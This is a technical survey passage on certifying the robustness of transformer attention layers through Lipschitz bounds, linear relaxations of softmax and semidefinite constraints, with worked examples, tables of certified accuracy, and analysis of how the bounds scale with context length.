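We can use the Kronecker product $\otimes$ to write the linear map as one large matrix, then compute the matrix's spectral norm by power iteration. Adding the norms of the separate terms would be simpler, but it would not account for any cancellation between heads or with the residual connection.

The remaining sum contains the change in the weights. The logits change by $\Delta A_l X^\top + X A_l \Delta^\top + \Delta A_l \Delta^\top$, which has length at most $\varepsilon(\xi_l + \varepsilon\|A_l\|)$ with $\xi_l = \|A_l X^\top\| + \|X A_l\|$. Havens and colleagues then use the Lipschitz constant 1 for softmax and bound $\|X'B_l\|$ by $\|XB_l\| + \varepsilon\|B_l\|$. Their theorem, which they call LoFAST, states that the deviation is at most

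$$\delta(X,\varepsilon) = \zeta(X)\,\varepsilon + \sum_l \varepsilon\,\big(\xi_l + \varepsilon\|A_l\|\big)\big(\|XB_l\| + \varepsilon\|B_l\|\big) .$$

Replacing $\xi_l$ with the exact norm of the linear map $\Delta \mapsto \Delta A_l X^\top + X A_l \Delta^\top$ tightens the bound. Using the sharp softmax constant of $1/2$ would halve the sum over heads with no drawback.

The tightness of the theorem's bound depends on the size of the tokens. For the scalar tokens $0$, $10$ and $-10$ with unit weights and no residual connection, $\zeta$ is only 1.1, but the sum contributes $400\,\varepsilon$ for small $\varepsilon$, while the true gain is 67. If we divide all tokens by 100, the sum contributes $0.04\,\varepsilon$ and the bound is nearly exact.

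A whole network can be certified by using the $\delta$ of each layer as the $\varepsilon$ of the next. This works well only if the other layers do not amplify perturbations. Havens and colleagues therefore leave attention unmodified but change much of what surrounds it. They replace LayerNorm with a projection that shortens vectors longer than $\sqrt d$ and leaves others unchanged. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, so it avoids the high gain of normalization near zero. Another projection limits the input of each attention head. They also make the feed-forward layers 1-Lipschitz and cap the norms of the value and output matrices at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. The tightest cap lowers the sensitivity but reduces accuracy on clean images.

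For a single attention layer with these restrictions, the theorem's bound is close to exact. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it limits the change in the output to 0.294, and a gradient search found a perturbation that changes the output by 0.286. A local Lipschitz bound from an earlier method, SpecFormer, gives 197.

The next table shows certified accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for small Vision Transformers of width 128. It compares LoFAST with α,β-CROWN, a general verifier that uses linear bounds. A dash means the verifier failed with an overflow.

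| Layers | Method | $\varepsilon = 0.02$ | $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | LoFAST | 29.1% | 16.0% | 3.0% | 0.055 |
| 3 | α,β-CROWN | 41.2% | 14.1% | – | 6.7 |
| 4 | LoFAST | 28.9% | 11.9% | 0.8% | 0.077 |
| 4 | α,β-CROWN | 42.9% | – | – | 13.3 |
| 5 | LoFAST | 27.6% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 0.094 |
| 5 | α,β-CROWN | 44.7% | – | – | 20.4 |

These radii are very small. A perturbation of length 0.1, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each number by less than half of one of the 255 brightness steps. α,β-CROWN ran out of memory at six layers. Havens and colleagues also applied LoFAST to sentiment classifiers with 32 tokens of width 64 and obtained nonzero certified accuracy for perturbed word embeddings.

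### The softmax slope of a given row

LoFAST uses the same softmax constant for every row, although a row's attention weights can make its slope much smaller. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* bounds the largest eigenvalue $\lambda$ of the softmax Jacobian through the two largest weights in the row, $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$:

$$\lambda \le g_1(p) = p_{(1)}\big(1 - p_{(1)} + p_{(2)}\big) .$$

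A short argument proves this when $p_{(1)} > p_{(2)} > 0$. In that case $\lambda$ lies between the two. The eigenvector equation $p_i v_i - p_i(p^\top v) = \lambda v_i$ makes $v_i$ proportional to $p_i/(p_i - \lambda)$, and the entries of $v$ sum to zero because the Jacobian maps $\mathbf 1$ to zero. Moving all terms except the largest weight's to the other side gives

$$\frac{p_{(1)}}{p_{(1)} - \lambda} = \sum_{i \ge 2} \frac{p_{(i)}}{\lambda - p_{(i)}} \le \frac{1 - p_{(1)}}{\lambda - p_{(2)}} ,$$

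and solving for $\lambda$ yields the formula. It is exact when all tokens other than the top one have equal weight. For the weights $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$, it gives 0.40, while the true value is 0.388. The row-sum bound $2p_{(1)}(1 - p_{(1)})$ from Nair's proof gives 0.50.

On the attention maps of ViT-L, a large Vision Transformer, the mean relative error of $g_1$ was 3.5%. It was 85% for the row-sum bound and about 2,000% for the simpler bound $p_{(1)}$. For one head before its output matrix, the paper then bounds the Jacobian of attention by

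$$\|W_V\|\Big(\|P\| + 2\,\|X\|^2\,\|A\|\,\max_i \|J_i\|\Big) ,$$

where $J_i$ is the softmax Jacobian of row $i$, whose norm is at most $g_1$. On 5,000 ImageNet images with 196 tokens each, this was tighter than earlier bounds based only on norms, including the region bound of Castin and colleagues.

The softmax term is largest when two tokens share nearly all the weight of a row. It is small when one token dominates or when many tokens share the weight evenly. The term is a maximum over rows, so one row split evenly between two tokens makes it large for the whole head. $\|P\|$ is 1 when all rows are uniform, but $\sqrt n$ (14 for 196 tokens) when every token attends to the same one. A head that concentrates on one common token therefore has a small softmax term but a large $\|P\|$.

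This bound still holds only at the given input. In a neighborhood where no logit in a row changes by more than $\eta$, the bound becomes $e^{2\eta} g_1$, by the variance argument used for bounded logits. For weights of 0.99 and 0.01 and $\eta = 1$, this raises the bound from 0.020 to 0.146, while the true maximum over the neighborhood is 0.129.

The same paper turns the formula into a training penalty, JaSMin, which adds the largest $\log g_1$ among the rows of each head to the loss. This pushes rows toward either one dominant token or an even spread. A variant penalizes $\log(g_1/g_k)$, where $g_k$ is the same expression computed from the $k$-th and $(k+1)$-th largest weights, and restricts even attention less. The variant cannot be applied directly to text generators, because the ratio is unbounded for the first $k-1$ tokens.

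On CIFAR-100, a ViT-B model trained without the JaSMin penalty classified 91.1% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 13.1% under PGD, a gradient-based attack that could change each pixel by up to 4/255. JaSMin raised this to 18.9% but lowered clean accuracy to 88.8%. The variant with $k = 10$ reached 15.5% and kept clean accuracy at 91.1%. Under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, at 2/255, accuracy rose only from 2.1% to 3.6%. These accuracies are not certified, because another attack might succeed where these failed. PGD also took only four steps.

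### Linear bounds on a region

CROWN and related verifiers bound every intermediate quantity above and below by linear functions, valid for all inputs in the region. They work backward from the predicted class's score minus a competing class's score to a linear lower bound $w^\top x + b$ in terms of the input. On a Euclidean ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x_0$, the minimum of this bound is $w^\top x_0 + b - \varepsilon\|w\|$. If the minimum is positive for every competing class, the prediction cannot change within the ball. The error in the bounds comes from softmax and products of input-dependent quantities, since bounds propagate through fixed matrices exactly.

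The first transformer verifiers split softmax into simpler functions:

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ge 2} e^{s_j - s_1}} .$$

The exponential is convex, so a chord bounds it from above and a tangent from below. The reciprocal gets the same treatment, but over a range that the first step has already widened. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, prove that keeping the curves where convexity allows is always at least as tight. They also split softmax in another way, as the exponential of a negative log-sum-exp, which improves the upper bound further. With two tokens it improves the lower bound too. For two tokens whose logits differ by at most 2 in either direction, their formulas give these bounds on a weight whose true value is 0.5:

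| Bounds | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.206 | 0.912 |
| Exponential and reciprocal, with curves | 0.210 | 0.790 |
| Log-sum-exp | 0.324 | 0.665 |

*GaLileo* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues) keeps linear bounds but derives them for softmax as a single function of $n$ variables, which avoids the accumulated error. In tests on sentiment classifiers, the average certified radii were up to 2.9 times as large as those from the older decomposition, at a similar running time. The radii still fell steeply with depth. For perturbations of one word's embedding in models of width 128 on SST, a set of movie-review sentences, the average Euclidean radius was 0.337 with three layers, 0.111 with six and 0.0047 with twelve. These models also omit the division in LayerNorm.

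Verifiers often know only an interval $[\ell_j, u_j]$ for each logit and need the smallest value of $c^\top p$ for given coefficients $c$. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, solve this problem exactly. With $y_j = e^{s_j}$, the objective becomes

$$\frac{\sum_j c_j y_j}{\sum_j y_j} .$$

If all $y_j$ but one are fixed, the derivative with respect to the remaining one never changes sign, so some minimum lies at a corner of the box. The box has $2^n$ corners, but at the minimum, tokens with coefficients below the optimal value take their upper limits and those with coefficients above it take their lower limits. Sorting the coefficients therefore leaves only $n + 1$ corners to try. No method that uses only $c$ and the separate intervals can give a better bound.

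The effect on certification can be large. For small attention models with 16 tokens that tell handwritten zeros from ones, the share of correctly classified images that could be certified rose from 20.3% with CROWN to 77.8% when every pixel could change by up to 0.03. For a full block with a feed-forward part on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, certified accuracy rose from 5.6% to 14.0% when every pixel could change by up to 0.02. Its accuracy on unchanged images was 70.8%. These models have one block and no normalization layers.

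In a controlled test on a single attention row, solving softmax exactly improved the lower bound by 0.048 compared with the log-sum-exp bounds. The remaining gap was 0.205, of which 0.157 came from bounding the values separately from the attention weights.

Products of signals need their own relaxation. If $x \ge \ell_x$ and $y \ge \ell_y$, then $(x - \ell_x)(y - \ell_y) \ge 0$, which rearranges to the linear lower bound $xy \ge \ell_y x + \ell_x y - \ell_x\ell_y$. The upper limits of $x$ and $y$ give a second lower bound in the same way. Both have the smallest average error over the box of any linear lower bound, equal to the product $h_xh_y$ of the two half-widths. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) observe in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* that every weighted average of the two bounds has this same average error. Because a certificate depends on the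 error at the worst input rather than the average error, they tune the weights by gradient descent to raise the certified margin.

They also derive a convex quadratic lower bound. With $m_x$ and $m_y$ for the midpoints of the box, it is

$$xy \ge xy + \frac{h_y}{2h_x}(x - m_x)^2 + \frac{h_x}{2h_y}(y - m_y)^2 - h_xh_y .$$

Its average error is two thirds of $h_xh_y$, and every tangent plane to it is another valid linear bound. But in the experiments, averaging the older bounds mostly worked better than choosing tangents. For three-layer models of width 256, it raised the average Euclidean radius for one perturbed word from 0.130 to 0.142 on Yelp reviews and from 0.271 to 0.279 on SST. Checking one radius took up to 100 seconds instead of 21.

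### What quadratic constraints and linear bounds each miss

Separate intervals do not capture how logits move together. With the keys $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ again, no scaling by $\sqrt{d_h}$, and a query that moves by at most 0.1 from zero, each logit can change by up to 1.005. Nearly all of this change is a shift common to both logits, so neither weight can exceed 0.5498. The softmax constraint with the mean subtracted gives a bound of 0.5500. Vertex-Softmax gives 0.882, which is exact for two separate intervals of $\pm 1.005$, but those intervals allow logit combinations that the query cannot produce. Bounding the difference of the logits directly, as the formulas of Wei and colleagues permit, would fix this example. With many tokens, separate intervals for the differences again lose information.

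An incremental quadratic constraint also forces the output change to zero as the input change goes to zero. Linear bounds leave a gap even at the given input, where the log-sum-exp bounds in the two-token table above allow any weight from 0.324 to 0.665. Linear bounds on the output alone therefore cannot prove a Lipschitz constant or show that a disturbance in a feedback loop dies out.

Quadratic constraints on differences do not capture saturation. Let the query in the $\tanh$ example start at 0.5 and vary between 0.2 and 0.8. The logits then stay in $[2, 8]$ and $[-8, -2]$, and Vertex-Softmax gives the exact minimum output of 9.64, a change of only 0.36. The global softmax constraint allows a change of 30. Using the steepest softmax slope on this region reduces that to 2.1, which is still about six times too large because this bound applies the steep slope at 0.2 to the whole path. A quadratic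 constraint with a constant term, as in DeepSDP, can express saturation, but it no longer gives a gain.

The shape of the perturbation set also matters. If every pixel of a Fashion-MNIST image can change by up to 0.02, intervals describe the set of possible changes exactly. The smallest Euclidean ball containing that set has radius 0.56, so it also includes a change of 0.56 in a single pixel, and a certificate for the ball has to cover far more perturbations than necessary.

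The two approaches also complement each other in practice. LoFAST consists of norm bounds, which are the simplest quadratic constraints. For a three-layer Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, α,β-CROWN alone certified 14.4% of the images. Running LoFAST first, and α,β-CROWN only on the images LoFAST could not certify, raised the share to 20.0% and cut the average time from 6.1 to 4.2 seconds per image in tests by Havens and colleagues.

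## How bounds and certificates grow with context length

Published certificates for attention cover short inputs, such as 16 image patches or 32 words, while language models process thousands of tokens at once. A longer context can increase both the bound on the gain and the computation needed to find that bound.

### The square-root bound

Castin and colleagues bound the gain of one attention head when no token vector is longer than $R$. As before, let $A$ be the matrix that produces the logits, $s_{ij} = x_i^\top A x_j$, and write $c = \|A\|R^2$, so that every logit lies in $[-c, c]$. In the Frobenius norm, the Lipschitz constant of unmasked attention is at most

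$$\sqrt3\,\|W_V\|\sqrt{c^2(4n+1) + n}\,.$$

For masked attention, where a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, their bound has $n+1$ in place of $4n+1$. Their proof also gives $n+1$ for unmasked attention. The masked and unmasked bounds both grow like $\sqrt n$. With unit weights ($\|A\| = \|W_V\| = 1$) and $R = 1$, the unmasked bound with $4n+1$ is about 122 at $n = 1{,}000$ and 1,225 at $n = 100{,}000$. The masked bound is about 77 and 775 at the same lengths.

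Earlier bounds grew much faster. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* restates one with the factor $n(n+1)\|X\|_F^2$, which gives about 2 billion for 1,000 tokens in the same setting. That paper's own local bound, given in the previous section, can grow linearly with $n$ because it contains $\|X\|^2$.

The square root appears because many tokens can attend to the same one. If all $n$ tokens attend almost entirely to one token and its value moves by $\delta$, all $n$ outputs move by about $\delta$, so their combined change has length about $\sqrt n\,\delta$.

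The proof by Castin and colleagues shows more precisely what matters. For small changes $\Delta x_j$ in the tokens, output $i$ changes by at most

$$\|W_V\|\Big[(1+c)\Big(\sum_j p_{ij}\|\Delta x_j\|^2\Big)^{1/2} + c\,\|\Delta x_i\|\Big].$$

The 1 accounts for the change in the values, the first $c$ for the keys and the second $c$ for the query. Let $\kappa$ be the largest total attention that any token receives, which is the largest column sum of the attention matrix. Combining the changes of all outputs then gives a gain of at most

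$$\|W_V\|\big[(1+c)\sqrt\kappa + c\big] .$$

If all tokens attend evenly to each other, $\kappa$ is 1 and the gain does not grow with $n$. If they all attend to the same token, $\kappa$ is $n$. In a layer where each token attends only to the last $w$ tokens, at most $w$ tokens can attend to any one of them, so $\kappa \le w$ however long the text is.

Trained models often concentrate attention on a few tokens, called attention sinks. In a text generator, the sink is often the first token. If this token is a fixed start marker that users cannot change, it does not loosen the bound. The first token attends only to itself, so changing other tokens does not affect its vector in any layer, and $\kappa$ need only cover the tokens that can change.

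### When the square root is unavoidable

Castin and colleagues also construct inputs that reach the $\sqrt n$ growth. Let $W_V$ be the identity, and suppose that $A$ has an eigenvalue $-g$ with unit eigenvector $v$. Place one token at $Rv$ and the other $n-1$ at $-Rv$. Each of the others has a logit of $gR^2$ for the single token and $-gR^2$ for the rest. The Lipschitz constant is therefore at least

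$$\frac{\sqrt{n-1}}{1 + (n-1)\,e^{-2gR^2}} ,$$

which is at least $\sqrt{n-1}/2$ as long as $n \le 1 + e^{2gR^2}$. A positive eigenvalue works too, but counts for only an eighth of its size.

In pretrained BERT (a text encoder) and GPT-2, Castin and colleagues found $gR^2$ values of roughly 100 to 1,000. Even at $gR^2 = 100$, the condition holds beyond $10^{86}$ tokens. At 11.3, the logit limit from QK normalization, it would still hold up to 6.7 billion tokens.

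With unit weights and $R = 1$, the condition fails beyond eight tokens. With these values, the logits lie between $-1$ and $1$, so no token can receive much attention in a long context, and the bound of 122 is far too high.

### A bound that does not depend on length

For such cases, Castin and colleagues give a bound that holds for every $n$, based on calculations by Geshkovski and co-authors:

$$\|W_V\|\,(1 + 3c)\,e^{2c} .$$

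They derive it by treating the text as a probability distribution in which each of the $n$ tokens has weight $1/n$. To receive most of the attention despite its small weight, a token needs logits about $\log n$ above the others. The bound therefore depends exponentially on the limit on the logits instead of on $n$.

The bound with $\kappa$ gives a similar result with a smaller exponent. In unmasked attention, no weight exceeds $e^{2c}/n$, so $\kappa$ is at most $e^{2c}$ and the gain grows at most like $c\,e^{c}$. This is the right rate, since Castin and colleagues show that for large $R$ and $n$ close to $e^{2gR^2}$, some inputs have a gain of at least about $\tfrac12 gR^2 e^{gR^2}$.

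The table compares the bounds for unmasked attention with $\|W_V\| = 1$. The last column gives a gain that some input reaches when $W_V = I$ and $A$ is a negative multiple of $I$.

| Logit limit $c$ | Tokens | Square-root bound | Length-free bound | Bound with $\kappa \le \min(n, e^{2c})$ | Gain reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 122 | 30 | 6.4 | 1 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 1,225 | 30 | 6.4 | 1 |
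| 10 | 1,000 | 1,097 | $1.5 \times 10^{10}$ | 358 | 32 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 10,968 | $1.5 \times 10^{10}$ | 3,488 | 316 |

Castin and colleagues state the same length-free bound for masked attention, but it fails when $A = 0$. Every token then averages evenly over itself and the earlier ones, and the bound on the gain is $\|W_V\|$. With two tokens and $W_V$ equal to the identity, that bound is 1, but moving the first token by 1 moves the first output by 1 and the second by 0.5, a combined change of about 1.12 in Euclidean norm.

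A slightly larger bound does hold for all context lengths. No attention weight in row $i$ exceeds $e^{2c}/i$. By Hardy's inequality, replacing each number in a sequence with the average of the numbers up to that point at most doubles the sequence's Euclidean norm. Together these facts give the bound $\|W_V\|\,[\,2(1+2c)\,e^{2c} + c\,]$, which is about $45\,\|W_V\|$ for $c = 1$.

Dividing attention by the length-free bound would guarantee a gain of at most 1, but Castin and colleagues warn that this would drastically weaken the layer on shorter inputs. They think dividing by the square-root bound is promising when the input length is fixed, as in image models.

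A bound that does not depend on context length is more useful for theory. In *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) treat text as a distribution to prove that a prompt of any length can convey only a limited amount of information to a given transformer. The limit depends on the model's parameters and on $R$. Their Lipschitz constant is exponential in $R^2$, so the proof does not imply that current models are near the limit.

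### Measured growth

Castin and colleagues measured how the gain grows on real text by feeding passages from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles to BERT and GPT-2. For every even length from 2 to 100 tokens, they took ten passages and computed the norm of the Jacobian of a multi-head attention layer. At 100 tokens of width 768, this Jacobian is a 76,800 × 76,800 matrix. Power iteration avoids building the matrix because it needs only products of the Jacobian and its transpose with vectors.

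In BERT and in a randomly initialized GPT-2, the gain grew roughly like $n^{1/4}$ for both masked and unmasked attention. At this rate, making the text ten times longer raises the gain by a factor of 1.8, compared with 3.2 for square-root growth.

The gain grew like $\sqrt n$ on inputs that the researchers built using the two-cluster arrangement from the lower bound, after gradient ascent had failed to find such inputs. The constructed token vectors were about as long as real ones in BERT, but unrealistically long in the untrained GPT-2, where they had length 100 and real ones averaged 27.7. Shorter vectors gave slower growth in that model.

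In pretrained GPT-2, by contrast, the gain grew like $n^{0.27}$ in the first attention layer and like $n^{0.52}$, slightly faster than the square root, in the seventh. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes a fixed $R$. GPT-2's learned position vectors are much longer for the first few positions than for the rest, so the average size of the tokens entering attention depends on the length of the text, even after normalization.

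These measurements stop at 100 tokens and come from two old, small models, so extrapolating the $n^{1/4}$ growth to 100,000 tokens would be speculative. They also cover only individual inputs, so they are not certificates.

### How the choice of norm changes the answer

The Frobenius norm adds up the changes of all $n$ outputs. Emadi instead measures a change by the token that moves the most. An average of vectors is never longer than the longest of them, so averaging over the values cannot amplify a change in this norm.

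The path through the logits does not depend on $n$ either. If no token moves by more than a small $\varepsilon$, no logit changes by more than $2\|A\|R\,\varepsilon$. By the inequality $\|\Delta p\|_1 \le \|\Delta s\|_\infty$, the total change in a row's attention weights has the same limit. The values have length at most $\|W_V\|R$, so the gain is at most

$$\|W_V\|\,(1 + 2c) .$$

With unit weights and $R = 1$, this bound is 3 for every context length. Emadi's bound for several heads has the same form, with separate norms for the query and key matrices.

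Any bound on the combined change of all outputs must include the factor $\sqrt n$, because constructed inputs reach it. Emadi calls the factor spurious because transformers handle long texts without becoming correspondingly unstable. The largest-token norm leaves it out because that norm measures only the token that changes most.

*Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm* (2024) uses the same norm. It proves that attention, masked or not, has a gain of at most 1 with respect to its queries, keys and values if none of these has a root mean square above 1. Since each token supplies a query, a key and a value, the gain with respect to the tokens is again at most 3. The proof divides the query-key products by the head dimension instead of its square root. This keeps the logits between $-1$ and $1$, so attention cannot be sharply focused in long contexts.

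Newhouse and colleagues extend this result to larger queries, keys and values, and use it for their certified language models, so neither of their bounds, 10 and $10^{264}$, depends on context length. The second bound is larger mainly because the cap on the weight norms is raised from 1 to 16, which compounds over the layers. Changing the norm does not always completely remove the dependence on $n$. For the distance-based attention of Kim and colleagues, the bound in the largest-coordinate norm still grows logarithmically with $n$.

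Suppose an attacker may move every token by up to $\varepsilon$. A bound $L$ in the largest-token norm guarantees that no output token moves by more than $L\varepsilon$, however long the text is. The Frobenius norm of the whole perturbation can reach $\sqrt n\,\varepsilon$, which is about $316\,\varepsilon$ for 100,000 tokens. A certificate for a Frobenius ball of radius $\rho$ therefore covers this attack only up to $\varepsilon = \rho/\sqrt n$.

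The largest-token bound does not improve when only one token changes. If attention is spread evenly over 1,000 tokens, moving one value by $\varepsilon$ moves each output by only $\varepsilon/1{,}000$. The bound still allows $\varepsilon$, because it has to cover the case where all values move by $\varepsilon$ in the same direction.

The largest-token norm is usually better for next-token prediction, because only the last output matters. No single token can move further than the Frobenius length of the whole perturbation, so the bound $L$ also covers every perturbation of Frobenius length $\varepsilon$. Layers that act on tokens separately have the same gain in both norms. With 24 attention layers and 1,000 tokens, a factor of $\sqrt n$ per layer would multiply the bound by $10^{36}$.

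Quadratic constraints can handle this norm, although it is not itself quadratic. Give each input token its own weight $\mu_j \ge 0$ and look for a proof that

$$\|\Delta o_i\|^2 \le \sum_j \mu_j\,\|\Delta x_j\|^2 .$$

If the weights $\mu_j$ sum to $\rho$, output $i$ moves by at most $\sqrt\rho$ times the largest token change. For fixed attention weights and $W_V = I$, choosing $\mu_j = p_{ij}$ gives $\rho = 1$, so the bound is tight in this case. But the $\mu_j$ depend on $i$, so a certificate built layer by layer needs a separate inequality for each of the $n$ outputs.

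Both norms compare only texts of equal length. *A Mathematical Theory of Attention* (2020) bounds attention in the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the weight of one distribution has to move to turn it into another. This distance is also defined for texts of different lengths, so it can cover an inserted or deleted word. In a model that encodes positions, an inserted word also shifts every later token, and the distance has to include those changes.

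### The size of the matrix inequality

A head that reads $n$ tokens has $n^2$ softmax outputs, or $n(n+1)/2$ with a causal mask. LipSDP gives every activation output a row in its matrix, and doing the same for attention leads to these sizes for one unmasked head:

| Tokens | Softmax outputs | Matrix entries | Memory at 8 bytes per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 3,025 | 9.2 million | 73 megabytes |
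| 1,000 | 1 million | $10^{12}$ | 8 terabytes |
| 100,000 | $10^{10}$ | $10^{20}$ | 800 million terabytes |

The first row is about the size of the 3,000-unit layer that took LipSDP 735 seconds in 2019. Doubling the context length multiplies the number of matrix entries by 16 and the work of factoring a dense matrix by 64, while the computation needed to run attention itself grows only about fourfold.

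The table leaves out most of the problem. Logits need another $n^2$ rows because they are products of signals, and the tokens need $nd$ more, or about 1 million for 1,000 tokens of width 1,024. At this context length, a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has about a billion softmax outputs.

The basic softmax constraint allows one free weight per row, so the solver would choose only 1,000 softmax weights per head. The hard part is checking that a matrix with a million rows has no positive eigenvalue.

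Many entries of this matrix are zero or repeated. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* writes the Jacobian of a head in terms of $n$ separate softmax blocks, one per query, with the same query-key and value matrices around each block. Attention rows interact only through the tokens they share. A solver could therefore store the shared matrices once and eliminate the softmax rows one block at a time, but the remaining problem would still contain all the token coordinates.

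### Symmetries that could shrink it

Unmasked attention without position information has a much stronger symmetry. Castin and colleagues note that reordering the tokens only reorders the outputs in the same way. If all tokens also have the same length limit, reordering turns one valid certificate into another with the same bound.

The average of all these reordered certificates is also valid, because the matrix inequality is linear in the unknowns. The solver can therefore search only the certificates that treat all tokens alike, without loosening the bound. This reduces the $n$ row weights to a single weight.

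The matrix shrinks further. An entry that relates the softmax outputs $p_{ij}$ and $p_{kl}$ can now depend only on which of the four indices are equal. There are 15 such patterns for any $n \ge 4$, so the trillion entries in the table take at most 15 different values. A change of coordinates splits the softmax part into many copies of four small blocks, with 2, 3, 1 and 1 rows. Including the logits doubles these sizes, and the token coordinates add $d$ rows to each of the first two blocks. The size of the problem then depends on the model's width but not on its context length.

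This reduction does not apply to most certificates of practical interest. A local certificate uses the attention weights at a given input, which differ from token to token. Position encodings also distinguish the tokens, and with a causal mask, any reordering of the tokens changes the layer. Forcing all rows of a text generator to share one weight still gives a valid certificate, but it may be looser because short and long rows are not equivalent.

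Time-shift symmetry is more useful for text generators. If a layer attends to only the last $w$ tokens and encodes only relative positions, it performs the same calculation at every step once the window is full. Each head then has $w$ softmax outputs per step, and the same multipliers can be used at every step. Control engineers developed integral quadratic constraints for a similar setting. Full causal attention lacks this symmetry because the number of tokens it attends to grows with each step.

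No published semidefinite certificate for attention appears to use any of these symmetries. Newhouse and colleagues multiply and add the bounds of individual layers, and leave the tighter methods of Fazlyab and colleagues to future work.

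## Attention variants with a known Lipschitz constant

Several researchers have changed the attention layer so that it has a finite Lipschitz constant by construction. Some replace the product of queries and keys, which has no finite gain on unbounded inputs. Others keep the product and limit the signals or weights that enter it.

### Scores from squared distances

Kim and colleagues score two tokens by the negative squared distance between query and key, a design known as L2 attention:

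$$s_{ij} = -\frac{\|W_Q x_i - W_K x_j\|^2}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad W_Q = W_K .$$

Tying the query and key weights ($W_Q = W_K$) is essential. With tied weights, a token's query equals its own key, so its score for itself is 0, the highest possible, and distant tokens get almost no weight. Without tying, a token's query can lie far from its own key and halfway between two other keys. Suppose the query weight is 1, the key weight is 2 and the tokens are 100, 55 and 45. The first token's query is 100 and the keys are 200, 110 and 90, so it splits its attention evenly between the other two tokens. A small change in the first token then moves its output about 100 times as far, and this factor grows with the square of the distance between those two tokens' keys.

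A short calculation shows how tying limits the gain. For token $i$, write $D_j^2 = -s_{ij}$. The gain through the scores depends on the average of $D_j^2$ under the attention weights. Since the token's own score adds 1 to the denominator, this average satisfies

$$\frac{\sum_{j \ne i} D_j^2\,e^{-D_j^2}}{1 + \sum_{j \ne i} e^{-D_j^2}} \le u_n , \qquad \text{where} \quad u_n e^{u_n + 1} = n - 1 .$$

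For the proof, we multiply both sides by the denominator, which turns the claim into $\sum_{j \ne i} e^{-D_j^2}(D_j^2 - u_n) \le u_n$. Each of the $n-1$ terms on the left is at most $e^{-(u_n+1)}$, so their sum is at most $(n-1)e^{-(u_n+1)}$. The number $u_n$ grows slightly more slowly than $\log n$. It is 4.4 for 1,000 tokens and 8.4 for 100,000.

Up to a product of weight norms, the bounds of Kim and colleagues are

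$$4u_n + \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \quad \text{(largest-coordinate norm)}, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{n}{d_h}}\,(4u_n + 1) \quad \text{(Euclidean norm)} .$$

The two bounds grow like $\log n$ and $\sqrt n \log n$, and they hold for tokens of any size. For 1,000 tokens, they are 18.7 and 591 if the weight norms and $d_h$ are 1. In the earlier example with tokens $0$, $r$ and $-r$, the first output now moves at most 1.65 times as fast as its token for every $r$. With dot products, the factor was 67 at $r = 10$.

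The theorem also requires multiplying the values by $W_Q^\top W_Q/\sqrt{d_h}$. Otherwise, two tokens could be far apart in a direction that $W_Q$ maps to zero. This distance would not affect the scores, but the values could differ without limit.

Kim and colleagues tested the design on character-level language modeling with the Penn Treebank, a collection of news text. Replacing dot products with distances hardly changed the test loss, and tying the weights made it slightly worse. They then divided the attention output by its bound in the largest-coordinate norm, so that its Lipschitz constant was at most 1. This clearly raised the loss at a given depth, but adding layers made up for much of it. The table shows the best test losses with a fixed learning rate:

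| Layers | Dot product | L2, tied | L2, divided by its bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.061 | 1.168 | 1.246 |
| 6 | 1.021 | 1.023 | 1.103 |
| 10 | 1.025 | 1.019 | 1.072 |
| 12 | failed to train | 1.008 | 1.060 |
| 16 | failed to train | 1.027 | 1.029 |
| 18 | failed to train | 1.034 | 1.031 |

The dot-product model reached its best loss, 1.017, with eight layers. The model with a certified attention layer needed 16 layers to reach 1.029. The models are small, and the certificate covers only the attention branch, not the layer normalization that follows, so the results are weak evidence of how certifying a whole network would affect its loss or the number of layers it needs.

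### Rescaled scores and cosine attention

Dasoulas et al. proposed Lipschitz normalization for graph neural networks in 2021. It keeps the dot product but divides the scores by a number computed from the norms of the queries, keys and values. Brau et al. call this a lighter alternative to replacing the dot product.

The simplest version divides the logits by the largest squared token length. For the scalar tokens $0$, $r$ and $-r$, the gain $1/3 + 2r^2/3$ then becomes $1/3 + 2/3 = 1$ for every $r$. However, no logit can exceed 1 in size, which prevents sharply focused attention in long contexts. If one outlier token is 100 times longer than the rest, the logits between the other tokens shrink to at most 0.0001, and those tokens attend to each other almost evenly.

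LipsFormer, the image model of Qi and colleagues, normalizes each vector separately, so one outlier does not affect the other tokens' scores. It uses scaled cosine attention:

$$o_i = \nu \sum_j p_{ij}\,\hat v_j, \qquad p_{ij} \propto e^{\tau\,\hat q_i^\top \hat k_j}, \qquad \hat q = \frac{q}{\sqrt{\|q\|^2 + \epsilon}} ,$$

with $\hat k$ and $\hat v$ defined in the same way and two scalars $\nu$ and $\tau$. All three normalized vectors are shorter than 1, so both products in attention have bounded factors. If no token moves by more than $\delta$, each normalized vector moves by at most $\delta/\sqrt\epsilon$ times the norm of its weight matrix. With the inequality $\|\Delta p\|_1 \le \|\Delta s\|_\infty$ for softmax, the gain in the largest-token norm is at most

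$$\frac{\nu}{\sqrt\epsilon}\,\big(\|W_V\| + \tau\|W_Q\| + \tau\|W_K\|\big) .$$

For unit weight norms, $\nu = 1$, $\tau = 10$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, the bound is 21,000. It does not depend on the context length, but it becomes infinite at $\epsilon = 0$. According to Newhouse and colleagues, the official LipsFormer code seems to use $\epsilon = 0$ for queries and keys.

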